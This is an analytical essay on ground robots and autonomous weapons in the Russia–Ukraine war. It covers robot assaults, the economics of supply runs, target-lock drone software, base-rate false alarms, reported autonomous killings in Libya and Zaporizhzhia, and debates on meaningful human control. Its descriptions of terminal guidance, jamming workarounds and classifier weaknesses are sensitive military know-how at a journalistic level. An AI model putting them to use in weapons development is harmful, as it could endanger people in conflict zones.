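In December 2024 a Ukrainian National Guard brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using dozens of ground robots and flying drones but no infantry. Some of the ground robots had machine guns, according to The Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones* (2024). The brigade had about 2,000 soldiers on its 8-kilometre stretch of front, against roughly 6,000 Russians. UNIAN's *На Харківщині нацгвардійці здійснили унікальний штурм роботів*, drawing on a Forbes report, adds that the robots helped clear the trenches but that holding them afterwards was the main problem.

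The best-known success came in the summer of 2025, also in the Kharkiv region. Ukraine had already lost soldiers trying to storm a trench there. This time the unit sent small remote-controlled vehicles, each carrying 30 kilograms of explosives. A flying drone dropped a bomb to clear the way, and one robot drove in and blew itself up while the others waited nearby. Two Russian soldiers then held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender, and walked over to the Ukrainian lines. President Zelensky announced in April 2026 that, for the first time in the war, Ukraine had taken a position and prisoners using only uncrewed machines.

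Zelensky's claim concerns who was physically present. Operators still controlled the attack remotely, steering the robots and deciding when to detonate them. The garrison was also very small.

Later attacks were more elaborate. In February 2026 Russian soldiers were using a school in Kupiansk as an ammunition store and a base for a drone team, and had put nets over the windows to keep drones out. Ukrainian operators, working from a city far from the front, sent in ground robots at night during a snowstorm, which hid them from Russian drones. One fired rockets at the building to drive the soldiers away from the windows. Two others carried in large explosive charges, which set off the stored ammunition and brought the building down. The officer who planned the attack told the Deccan Herald that at least nine Russians were inside.

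In May the 100th Mechanised Brigade attacked with three robots. One drew attention while another carried 300 kilograms of explosives to a Russian shelter, according to 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов*. Noone describes an attack north of Dobropillia in which operators of two machine-gun robots and three flying drones killed a five-man Russian squad. Another assault unit published footage, possibly of the same fight, of machine-gun robots firing on Russian soldiers who did not realise their attackers were robots. The unit told reporters that all the robots came back, according to Antena 3's *Imagini în premieră*. In July an uncrewed boat landed a ground robot with a machine gun on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit. Bidochko reports that the robot engaged targets there, but Noone calls the outcome unclear.

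The largest reported attack seems to have failed. In late October 2026, according to Russian sources, Ukraine's Third Army Corps sent 28 ground robots against Russian positions in the Lyman sector. Eighteen carried a pair of single-shot grenade launchers, two had automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives to detonate on arrival. The Russians claim to have spotted the robots early and stopped them with FPV and bomb-dropping drones. Ukraine had not confirmed the attack by 6 November, according to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026), so the number and the result rest on Russian accounts and footage.

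Axe (2026), in *Роботи замість піхоти*, calls this the largest confirmed attack of its kind. He notes that the video does not show whether any robot got close enough to attack, and argues that the next 28 might get through because Ukraine builds so many. But numbers alone may not be enough. This attack took place in daylight, when drone pilots can easily find slow vehicles on open ground, while the robots at Kupiansk operated in darkness and snow.

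The Third Army Corps had more success with armed robots in Operation Vivaldi, a counter-offensive in the same area earlier in 2026. Some robots fired grenade launchers at Russian fortifications, then drove in and exploded. Heavy flying drones carried others over the front and set them down in the Russian rear. The corps also jammed Russian drones while its robots advanced. Its commander, Andrii Biletskyi, claims that the operation recovered 277 square kilometres, though the corps' own accounts don't show how much of that was due to ground robots.

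Both armies choose what footage to release and have reasons to show their successes and keep quiet about their failures. The public record therefore gives a good idea of what armed robots can do when they work, but no reliable success rate.

### Holding a position

Holding ground is the task robots have taken over least. According to the Deccan Herald, most ground robots last about 24 hours before their batteries run out or the enemy finds and destroys them. Soldiers still have to move into a captured trench, at least to change the batteries. A robot with a machine gun can cover a road, but it cannot easily search a cellar, repair a collapsed dugout or clear its own jammed gun.

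Even so, machines now do much of the work of holding the front. A dozen people can watch several kilometres because drones search the ground ahead of them and attack much of what moves there. Noone reports that since the spring of 2026 Ukraine has also used ground robots more often to hold and retake positions. But people are still needed to occupy the positions, and the supply robots have to keep running partly to supply them.

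### What a supply trip costs

A simple sum shows why an army might accept losing many robots. Suppose a robot costs $30,000, carries 300 kilograms and has a 12 per cent chance of being lost on each trip. The expected loss per trip is

0.12 × $30,000 = $3,600.

The average robot lasts about eight trips. At 300 kilograms per trip, each kilogram it carries costs $12. If a soldier on foot carries 20 kilograms, the robot moves as much per trip as 15 soldiers.

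The robots may cost less than this. The military had received 1,028 of them through one ordering system for about 487 million hryvnias, or roughly $10,500 each at 45 hryvnias to the dollar. If such a robot carried 200 kilograms and faced the same risk, the expected loss would be $1,260 a trip, or about $6.30 per kilogram. Axe gives higher prices, with some models costing a few tens of thousands of dollars.

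The value of the exchange depends on the danger to the soldiers. If each faces a 1 per cent chance of being killed or wounded per trip, fifteen trips would mean 0.15 casualties on average, and the $30,000 robot would prevent one casualty for every $24,000 in expected losses. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, the figure would be $240,000. Neither risk is an estimate for the Ukrainian front, but even an expensive robot can seem worth its price on a road that drones watch all day.

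The calculation leaves out repairs, batteries, communications, crew wages and any cargo lost with the robot. If every loss happened on the way out, only 264 kilograms would arrive on average, at about $13.60 per kilogram. Delivering 15 loads also does not mean the army needs 15 fewer soldiers, because one soldier might have carried several of them over a few days, and some of the supplies might never have reached the position without the robot.

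The 12 per cent loss rate is also an assumption. It cannot be checked against Ukraine's mission totals, because units record successful missions and the totals may leave out robots lost on the way. Losses in individual cases range from six in seven attempts during the rescue to none reported in the machine-gun attack. A working life of 24 hours would fit the assumption if a trip took about three hours, but the 24-hour estimate includes robots whose batteries ran out as well as those that were destroyed.

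Supply figures allow a rough check on a loss rate of 12 per cent per trip. At October's pace, Ukraine would lose about 3,800 robots a month, or 45,000 a year. Contracts in the first half of 2026 covered robots at a rate of about 44,000 a year, and not all of those had necessarily arrived. A much higher average loss rate would therefore be hard to sustain, although some routes are surely far more dangerous than others.

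Figures for Russian losses are no more helpful. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted 4,073 Russian ground robots destroyed or disabled between 1 January and 23 November 2026, based on video that officials had checked. The monthly number fell from 460 in January to 215 in March and peaked at 511 in August (Fraza, *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів*, 2026). Yet *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) gives the Ukrainian General Staff's tally for the whole war since 2022 as only 3,213. The two bodies evidently count differently, and the ministry may be including robots that Russia later recovered and repaired. Even a reliable count would not give a loss rate, because the number of Russian trips is unknown.

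### Batteries, terrain, radio links and crews

Range depends heavily on load and design. The Varkhan, a four-wheeled Ukrainian robot, can carry 300 kilograms for 37 kilometres or travel 50 kilometres empty, according to Mint (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s VATAG Ground Robot Can Now Travel for Up to 12 Hours* describes a larger robot with a range of 100 kilometres that hauls 2 tonnes. Such figures tend to describe good conditions. Mud and detours use up power, and a robot that has to wait for Russian drones to leave may finish its journey with little power left.

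Hills and vegetation also interfere with the radio link between a ground robot and its operator, whereas a drone in the air has a much clearer path. Many operators now use Starlink, a satellite internet service, which has kept robots connected for longer than ordinary radio. Robert Tollast, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Noone that Starlink is harder to jam but "not impervious". Ukraine has had an advantage since February 2026, when Starlink blocked Russian military use of its terminals. Tollast doubts that this advantage will last forever, since Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to block the service.

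A fibre-optic cable cannot be jammed, but it can snag on trees or rough ground and break. Ukraine is trying to fit several control links to each robot, so that one can take over if another fails, according to 24h's *Ukraine tung 28 robot lao vào phòng tuyến Nga* (2026). Self-driving software could also help. In a test on a real mission, a robot drove nearly 20 kilometres without its operator intervening, but soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser to build a 3D model of it. Noone reports that even drones with the latest machine vision struggle with the churned-up ground between the armies.

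People also have to load each robot, plan its route, steer it and repair it, and a drone pilot often watches the ground ahead. In attacks, operators may outnumber the machines. These people are usually safer than the infantry they replace, but they need training, and *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* notes continuing demand for operators. Almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a company or battalion for ground robots. The army has therefore moved some soldiers into new jobs, many of them further from the enemy, and robots may do more to reduce deaths than to reduce the number of soldiers needed.

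### The claim of a revolution

Biletskyi has called the gradual replacement of infantry by ground robots the next "revolution" in warfare. His Third Army Corps aims to replace about a third of its front-line troops with uncrewed systems by the end of 2026, according to a Mint article based on a Reuters report. KATC (2026), an American broadcaster, reported more cautiously that he expects robots to take on up to a third of forward infantry roles soon. He also said that infantry now performs only about 10 per cent of the tasks it did before drones came to dominate the battlefield.

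It is unclear how to check whether the corps has met its aim. If a company has 60 soldiers for 100 posts, robots might do the work of another 30 without any soldier leaving the front. That would help fill gaps in the infantry, but the same number of people would be at risk. A better measure would be how many soldiers the corps keeps in forward positions for each kilometre of front, and how often it has to send people to supply them.

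Volodymyr Dehtiarov, a spokesman for the Ukrainian National Guard's Khartiia Corps, is more reserved. He told the Deccan Herald that nothing fundamentally new had appeared, only new tactics and training. Reuters expects infantry to remain essential because robots cannot go everywhere soldiers can and factories cannot build enough of them. Bidochko finds that the robots mainly take over work that soldiers used to do and add comparatively little to the army's ability to kill.

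The evidence fits her view better than Biletskyi's. Ground robots have changed how supplies reach the front, and the growth to more than 30,000 recorded missions a month is unlikely to be just publicity. In assaults, they have had a handful of well-documented successes against small garrisons, and one large attack apparently failed. If Biletskyi's 10 per cent figure is right, flying drones and artillery are a large part of the reason. Infantry may do far fewer jobs than it once did and still be decisive, because someone has to occupy the ground at the end.

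### Plans in Russia and the United States

Russia uses ground robots too, and Ukraine's count of hits suggests it uses many. As early as March 2024, Russian troops supported assaults near Avdiivka with tracked vehicles carrying automatic grenade launchers, and they later fielded other models, including the Kurier and the Impuls. According to Фокус's *Без единого пехотинца*, there is no confirmed case of Russia attacking with several dozen armed ground robots at once. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that when Russia loses robots, it has to send more soldiers and armoured vehicles on supply runs in their place.

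The United States is planning a much larger reorganisation. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to spread drones and robots across the armed forces. The US military has 11 combatant commands and last created one in 2019, according to *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (The Korea Times, 2026). The new command is meant to cover uncrewed systems generally, with ground robots only one part. Each service will also set up its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

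Hegseth concluded from the war in Ukraine that no one type of drone wins wars and that an army needs a system built to adapt, MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports. A preparatory effort called Project Agincourt is supposed to bring soldiers, engineers and companies together and move spending decisions closer to front-line units, much as Ukraine's points scheme does. The department plans to test the machines in realistic exercises and, where possible, in combat, and to create new careers for their operators, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

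The command does not exist yet. A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the target for a first working version and 7 January 2027 as the deadline for the Pentagon to propose a commander to President Trump. Vincent (2026) explains in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that creating such a combatant command requires a law. The project's leaders are due to discuss its powers with Congress by the end of December. If Congress does not pass legislation, Hegseth can delegate authority he already has, according to the memo.

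## How a weapon comes to select its own target

Nearly all the ground and air robots in Ukraine still attack targets that a person has picked. Weapons that find their own targets are much older than these robots, and navies had them first. A ship stands out from the sea around it, and there are usually few civilians nearby, so even a crude sensor can be good enough.

### Mines, torpedoes, guns and radar hunters

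During the Crimean War of 1853–56, a British and French fleet threatened St Petersburg. Russia could not beat the fleet in open water, so it laid contact mines off Kronstadt, the island fortress guarding the city. When a hull struck a mine, a glass tube inside the mine broke and set off the charge. In June 1855 two British ships, the Merlin and the Firefly, hit these mines but survived because the charges were small. By the Russo-Japanese War, mines were powerful enough to sink battleships, and they sank three in the spring of 1904.

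The people who lay a contact mine decide where and when to place it. It then explodes against any ship that hits it, including a neutral merchant ship or one of their own. Stray mines kept sinking civilian boats after the Russo-Japanese War, and in 1907 states agreed on the first rules for contact mines.

In the autumn of 1943, during the Battle of the Atlantic, Germany introduced the T5, an acoustic homing torpedo, to attack the escort ships that were hunting its submarines. The torpedo had underwater microphones in its nose and steered towards the side where propeller noise was louder. The submarine's commander still chose a ship and the moment to fire, but the torpedo followed whatever suitable noise it picked up. This could be the submarine's own noise, so crews had orders to dive deep and keep quiet after firing.

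The American equivalent, the Mark 24, came from OSRD's wartime research. An aircrew dropped it where a submarine had just dived, and it circled until it detected a sound to steer towards. If it came within about 12 metres of the surface, it went back to circling so that it would not hit a ship. Allied crews released about 200 of these torpedoes against submarines and sank 37.

Phalanx, the ship's gun described earlier, defends against guided missiles. Navies began looking for such a last line of defence after October 1967, when Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-built missiles. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the final 1,500 metres in five seconds, too little time for a sailor to report it, get an order and aim. The crew therefore decides beforehand, by switching the gun to automatic when it expects an attack. In January 2024 the American destroyer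 Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile.

Harpy, the missile that circles until it detects a radar, grew out of Israel's experience with air defences. In the war of October 1973, Egyptian and Syrian missile batteries shot down dozens of Israeli aircraft. Missiles that home on radar signals already existed, but radar crews had learned in Vietnam to switch off their radars when they suspected one was coming. A weapon that can stay in the air for hours can wait for the radar to come back on, and a radar that stays off cannot guide anti-aircraft missiles. The crew launching Harpy chooses only the area to search and the kinds of radar to attack.

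Harpy has a fairly easy recognition task, because few civilian devices transmit like an air-defence radar. A camera has a much harder one.

### How a camera-guided drone attacks

Published overviews of camera-guided weapons describe detection, classification, tracking and attack. Suppose a drone arrives over a farm where there is an army truck, a tractor and a burnt-out tank.

In detection, software marks the patches of the image that look like separate objects. In classification, it gives each patch a label and a score. Developers train the software on thousands of pictures from categories such as "military truck" or "person", as Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă* explains. A score of 0.9 for "military truck" means that the patch closely resembles the trucks in those pictures. The score can be read as a 90% chance that the object is a military truck only if someone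 has tested the software in similar surroundings and found that such labels are right nine times out of ten.

Tracking software follows an object from one video frame to the next while the drone, and perhaps the object, moves. If smoke or a tree hides a truck it is tracking, the software has to find the truck again and may start tracking a tractor instead. During the attack, the drone keeps correcting its course toward the tracked object until it hits.

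In most Ukrainian drones of this kind, a person chooses the target after classification and before tracking. Footage described in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* shows this sequence. The drone loses its signal several times on the way in. Just before the one-minute mark, the screen shows that the drone is waiting for the operator to confirm a target. Six seconds later it locks on, the message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone flies the rest of the way by itself.

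This is terminal guidance, which soldiers often call target lock. Companies sell it as a module, a small computer chip that sometimes comes with its own camera and fits many kinds of drone. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by a Washington research institute, found that manufacturers prefer small models trained on small sets of images, because they run on cheap chips and developers can retrain them quickly.

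A small software change turns such a drone into an autonomous weapon, as with the platoon's imaginary ground robot. The change replaces the operator's confirmation with a rule, such as "attack the object with the highest score for 'military truck'".

### Why jamming leads to autonomy

A jammer near the target cuts an FPV pilot's video link when the pilot needs it most. Jamming brings down at least half of all FPV drones before they reach a target, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), which summarises an article in the American magazine. Both armies turned first to fibre-optic cables and then to software that could finish an attack on its own, according to War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College.

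Russia began using machine vision with its Lancet-3 drone in the second half of 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. The newsletter Trench Art reports that in Ukraine, short-range FPV drones got it on a large scale from 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. Jamming is one reason for using it. Another is that on drones that communicate through Starlink, a steep dive can turn the antenna away from the satellite, according to a former operator quoted by UNIAN.

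An attack near the Russian-held village of Borysivka shows the appeal of terminal guidance, in which software steers a drone on its final approach. A scout drone had picked up signs of a Russian drone crew moving into abandoned warehouses. Two pilots attacked with ordinary drones and lost both to jamming. A third used a Bumblebee, a quadcopter with terminal guidance. His navigator checked the picture against a map and confirmed the building, the pilot switched control to the software, and the drone dived. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* reports that it lost contact near the ground but still hit the wall. It is unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone.

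Terminal guidance works only if the link lasts until the operator has picked a target. According to CSIS's study of Ukraine, the software can recognise targets from about 1 kilometre away in combat and up to 2 in ideal conditions, compared with 300 metres for earlier versions. At 25 metres a second, a drone that locks on at 1 kilometre flies the last 40 seconds without the operator's help. But if jamming starts 5 kilometres from the target, the operator loses the video feed long before the drone is close enough to lock on.

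A drone can still cross those 5 kilometres by itself, even without satellite navigation, which both sides also jam or falsify. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a Ukrainian quadcopter that works out where it is by comparing its camera's view of the ground with stored satellite images. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry describes the same method for long-range drones, which match roads and rivers.

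That is enough to hit a fuel depot, which will still be there when the drone arrives, but a truck may have driven off. If the operator has lost the camera feed by then, the drone has to search the area and choose a target itself, or go without one. An army could instead control the drone through a cable, fly a relay drone to carry the signal, or call off the attack, so jamming makes autonomous weapons attractive but not necessary. They would also let one person run many drones at once, which appeals to an army short of people.

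### Hit rates with and without guidance

The most widely quoted figures come from a March 2025 CSIS study of Ukraine, which Breaking Defense (2025) reported. Autonomous navigation, which in the study includes guidance on the final approach to the target, reportedly raises the share of drones that hit from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. An attack that once took eight or nine drones would then take one or two.

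The study draws on dozens of interviews with officers, officials and manufacturers. It presents the rates as approximate, and they should not be read as trial results. A hit may mean landing within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a chosen point. The study describes the gain as three- to fourfold, but that fits only if unguided drones hit about 20 per cent of the time. If they hit 10 per cent of the time, the gain would be seven- or eightfold.

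Resistance to jamming cannot explain the whole improvement. Suppose 100 piloted drones set out, jamming stops 50, and 15 of the others hit. The pilots who keep their link succeed 30 per cent of the time. If guidance saved all 50 jammed drones and they hit at the same rate, there would be 30 hits in total. To get 70 or 80, the software would also have to fly the last stretch much better than the average pilot. CSIS says that guidance makes up for a lack of skill, so beginners may benefit most.

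Experienced crews seem less impressed. In the Forbes article, also from March 2025, developers claimed a hit rate of about 80 per cent, but the commander of a National Guard drone unit called Typhoon reported mixed results from his own tests. Forbes judged that human pilots were still better. In November 2024, The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* reported that early tests showed far more hits with the new systems, which only a small part of the fleet then used. Ukraine started buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million drones of all kinds that its factories made that year.

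By November 2025 some pilots depended on guidance. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), one pilot described a 20-kilometre strike on what seemed to be a Russian tank and said his crew could not have hit it without guidance. Better software since March 2025 may have raised the true rates, or better jamming may have lowered them.

### Why an accurate classifier raises false alarms

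A drone's hit rate measures how often it reaches the object it is heading for. It doesn't measure whether that object is a proper target, a judgment left mostly to the person as long as a person picks the target. If the software picks instead, how often it chooses a proper target depends heavily on how rare such targets are.

Take an area with 1,000 objects that a drone might notice, of which 10 are military trucks. The classifier catches 95 per cent of the real targets and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everything else. On average it will flag

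0.95 × 10 = 9.5 real targets

and

0.01 × 990 = 9.9 other objects.

Slightly more than half of what it flags is therefore wrong, although it is right about each individual object 95 or 99 per cent of the time. The 990 harmless objects give it so many chances to make a mistake that even a low error rate adds up. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The same classifier does much better or worse elsewhere:

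| Real targets among 1,000 objects | Real targets flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 9.99 | 9% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| 100 | 95 | 9 | 91% |
| 500 | 475 | 5 | 99% |

A maker can honestly advertise a weapon as 95 per cent accurate after testing it on pictures of which half show tanks. Over a village, where few objects are tanks, half of what the same weapon identifies as tanks may be something else. Its identifications would be much more reliable at sea, where most fast objects closing on a warship are missiles.

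Designers can require a closer match before the weapon attacks, which reduces false alarms but misses more real targets. For 95 per cent of its alarms to be correct in the example with 10 targets, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless object in 2,000. A second, independent classifier of the same quality would help greatly, leaving about 9 real targets and 0.1 false alarms. But two checks by the same software through the same camera are not independent, and software that misidentified a certain type of tractor once will probably do so again. Before launch, commanders can also reduce the risk of false alarms by choosing an area with few civilian objects.

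### Decoys, unfamiliar scenes and surrender

The base-rate sum treats mistakes as accidents, but an enemy will try to cause them. Within weeks of meeting the T5 in 1943, Allied escorts were towing noisemakers that were louder than their own propellers. In February 1991 the American battleship Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to mislead an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, the Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the strips, and some of its rounds hit the Missouri. (The fatal accidents with the larger Patriot and Aegis systems also involved crews who trusted the machine too much.)

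Armies use inflatable tanks, nets and paint to fool camera-guided drones. According to CSIS's study of Ukraine, recognition software can detect some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but developers must keep updating it with new images from the front because the enemy keeps changing its tricks. The study also reports that AI still struggled with camouflaged targets, fast-moving targets and bad weather.

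A classifier can make mistakes even when no enemy is trying to fool it. If its training pictures show trucks on dry roads in summer, it may give a low score to a truck covered in snow and a high score to a snow-covered farm trailer. Soldiers also weld cages onto vehicles to stop drones, which changes the vehicles' outlines. A person who has never seen such a cage can usually guess what it is, but a classifier may put the vehicle in the wrong category and still give it a high score.

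Surrender is even harder for a machine to recognize. Humanitarian law forbids attacks on people who clearly show that they want to give up, or who are too badly wounded to fight. A classifier trained to find "person", or even "soldier", labels a man the same way before and after he drops his rifle. Developers could add pictures of raised hands and white flags, but people also raise their hands to climb out of a trench or wave at a friend, and the difference lies in what they mean by it. If a drone sends no video, no operator can see such signals. The two Russians who held up a cardboard sign in 2025 lived because operators were watching and could hold back the remaining robots.

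### Libya, 2020

Reports of autonomous attacks on people go back to a March 2021 UN document by a panel of experts investigating breaches of the arms embargo on Libya. The panel wrote that forces loyal to General Khalifa Haftar were "hunted down and remotely engaged" as they retreated from Tripoli in March 2020. ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage, which names the attackers as uncrewed combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 (a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives) and other loitering munitions. The passage adds that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

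The passage does not support newspaper claims that this was the first killing by a robot. The word "or" leaves open which weapon hit whom, and a weapon that can attack without a link to an operator may still have had one that day. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) noted that the experts imply deaths without reporting any. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reported that remains of a Kargu-2 were found in Libya. The remains show that somebody used one there, but not in which mode. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could pick and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. That denial is weak evidence, because companies have commercial reasons both to boast of autonomy and to deny it.

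### The "Terminator" test near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, told New Scientist about a test two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew for about ten minutes, covering 3 to 5 kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They then switched to a "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever the software recognised in a set area. The operators had no video and could not step in. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* called this the first autonomous killing of humans.

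The evidence is thin. Kokhanovskyi's company supplied the technology, he was not at the test, and he did not name the unit that carried it out. The Ukrainian outlet Inshe TV reports that there is no recording of the attack. Piloted drones flew over afterwards and found several dead soldiers and a truck. The unit concluded that the quadcopters had hit them, but something else could have killed the soldiers on such a violent stretch of front. Kokhanovskyi also placed the test within a Ukrainian counter-offensive, yet in mid-2024 Russia was doing most of the attacking around Chasiv Yar. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) rightly treats the story as unconfirmed.

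Kokhanovskyi said the technology had gone no further because the defence ministry bans full autonomy in the last stage of an attack. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom reported that an officer from another regiment told New Scientist his unit always keeps an operator in control. If the test happened as described, it was an exception to normal practice.

### Russia's V2U and the strike on Zaporizhzhia

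The evidence for Russian autonomous weapons comes from wreckage, which is more reliable than an interview. Opinion has shifted as more wreckage has been found. Nover reports in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study of Ukraine, was still saying in March 2025 that "killer robots" were not yet in use there. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War also wrote that drones with machine vision could not tell targets apart by themselves.

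About a year later, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon, a small attack drone called the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who took captured V2Us apart found a computer able to run recognition software but none of the parts an operator would need to control the drone. Ukrainians had also seen V2Us fly through heavy jamming, pick targets and stay in groups, apparently by recognising markings painted on one another. V2Us may not all be alike, since *Lethal algorithms*, a September 2026 essay by the weapons specialist McAuliffe, says that versions from late 2025 lack communications equipment.

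A missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody could approve or stop the attack. Drones controlled through fibre-optic cables also need no antenna, but investigators would notice the cable spool. A missing antenna does not show that the drone chose its target, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates does not need one either. Evidence of choice has to come from the software or from how the drone behaved.

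The best-documented attack with both kinds of evidence took place in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian investigators think software was controlling the drone. It came in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. Molniya drones recovered in the city had cameras but no antennas, and contained small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The computer from this strike was not encrypted. On it, investigators found terrain images for navigation and code that they said showed which kinds of object the drone was supposed to recognise and attack.

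They believe that operators sent the drone to that petrol station and that the software was meant to pick the exact point to hit, probably the propane tanks. The drone never got there because it failed to get round a building and hit a wall, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

Almost all of this comes from one side in the war. Officials showed the reporters two other drones that contained Nvidia modules, but the published article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Bondar called their deaths the first documented civilian deaths from such a Russian drone. Her institute's report on Russia had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, though "casualties" can include the injured.

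The attack's degree of autonomy is also debatable. Meduza calls the drone fully autonomous, while McAuliffe speaks of partial autonomy because people picked the general target area. By the Geneva talks chair's reading, the drone might even fall outside the characterisation, since the attackers had determined the target and left only the aiming point to the software. The three deaths are weak evidence of how well the software tells targets apart, because people chose a petrol station as the target and the drone crashed on the way there.

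### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine has described attacks of its own in which nobody gave the final approval. In June 2025 it smuggled drones in lorries close to Russian air bases and said they hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine says that when some drones lost their signal, software kept them on a planned route and their warheads armed automatically on detecting a target. Planners had chosen the bases and the aircraft long before, so the attack resembles a fire-and-forget missile more than Harpy.

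The tests in Crimea went further. Censor.NET reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister until the summer of 2026, said Ukraine had been testing a fully autonomous system there for several months. He said it had attacked fuel stores and military equipment and killed no civilians. The claim is somewhat credible, because a government gains little sympathy by admitting to such weapons. But it rests on his word, and without a video link, Ukrainian forces would have had to inspect each site in occupied territory to know whom the drones had hit.

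His account is hard to reconcile with the ban Kokhanovskyi mentioned. At the same press event in June, participants said the government still required a person to identify and confirm each target, although officials were discussing with companies whether to relax this rule. Either the tests in Crimea had an exemption, or the rule was already weakening.

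## What meaningful human control means

Ukraine requires a person to confirm each target, but its rule doesn't specify how much that person has to know. Participants in the debate began using the word "meaningful" to address this question.

A British campaign group, Article 36, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on Britain's policy towards autonomous weapons. By 2014 it was a central theme of the UN discussions, as Liu and Xu recount in *Human-controllable AI* (2025). The group later explained the phrase by observing that hardly anyone accepts a machine that uses force with no human control, and that a person who fires because a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, has little control either. By 2016 the group was asking for predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user about the weapon and its surroundings, enough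 time to judge and step in, and a way to hold people to account.

Article 36 wanted meaningful human control over "individual attacks", but in humanitarian law one attack can include many strikes. If an army could count a week of strikes by a swarm of drones as a single attack, one approval would cover them all. The group therefore also wants limits on the area a weapon may cover and on how long it may run.

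### Horowitz and Scharre's three components

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had helped to write the Pentagon's policy, gave a more exact account in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). It has three components:

- People make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have enough information to make sure that an attack is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
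- Designers have built and tested the weapon, and armed forces have trained its users, so that people can control it effectively.

Horowitz and Scharre began with weapons that armies already use, because a definition that hardly any weapon in history could meet would be a poor guide to new ones. An archer, for example, cannot call back an arrow. None of the three components therefore requires an off switch, and an army can satisfy them all before launch. The components don't specify how much information is "enough", which is what people mostly disagree about.

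### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, asked in 2018 what kind of control is needed for someone to be responsible for the result. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Under that theory, a driver who runs a red light is responsible if the way she makes decisions responds to reasons (she would have stopped for a child on the crossing) and is her own rather than, say, a hypnotist's.

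Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea from one person's mind to systems of people and machines, and set two conditions for meaningful human control.

**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. We can test for this by asking what the system would do if the facts were different. For example, if a school bus pulled up beside a targeted radar, the weapon's designers and users would have a strong reason not to attack, so a weapon that tracks their reasons would call off the attack.

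**Tracing** means that the system's actions lead back to at least one of the people who designed or used it. That person must understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible.

The word "traceable" had a different meaning in the Geneva drafts. According to a United Nations transcript, Britain explained in September 2026 that engineers call a system traceable if its data and the logic behind its outputs can be reconstructed. An army might reconstruct every step of a mistaken strike this way and still find that nobody had understood the weapon beforehand.

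Under the tracking condition, more autonomy can mean more control. A sea mine that could distinguish a warship from a ferry would do more by itself than an old contact mine, and its behavior would better match human reasons.

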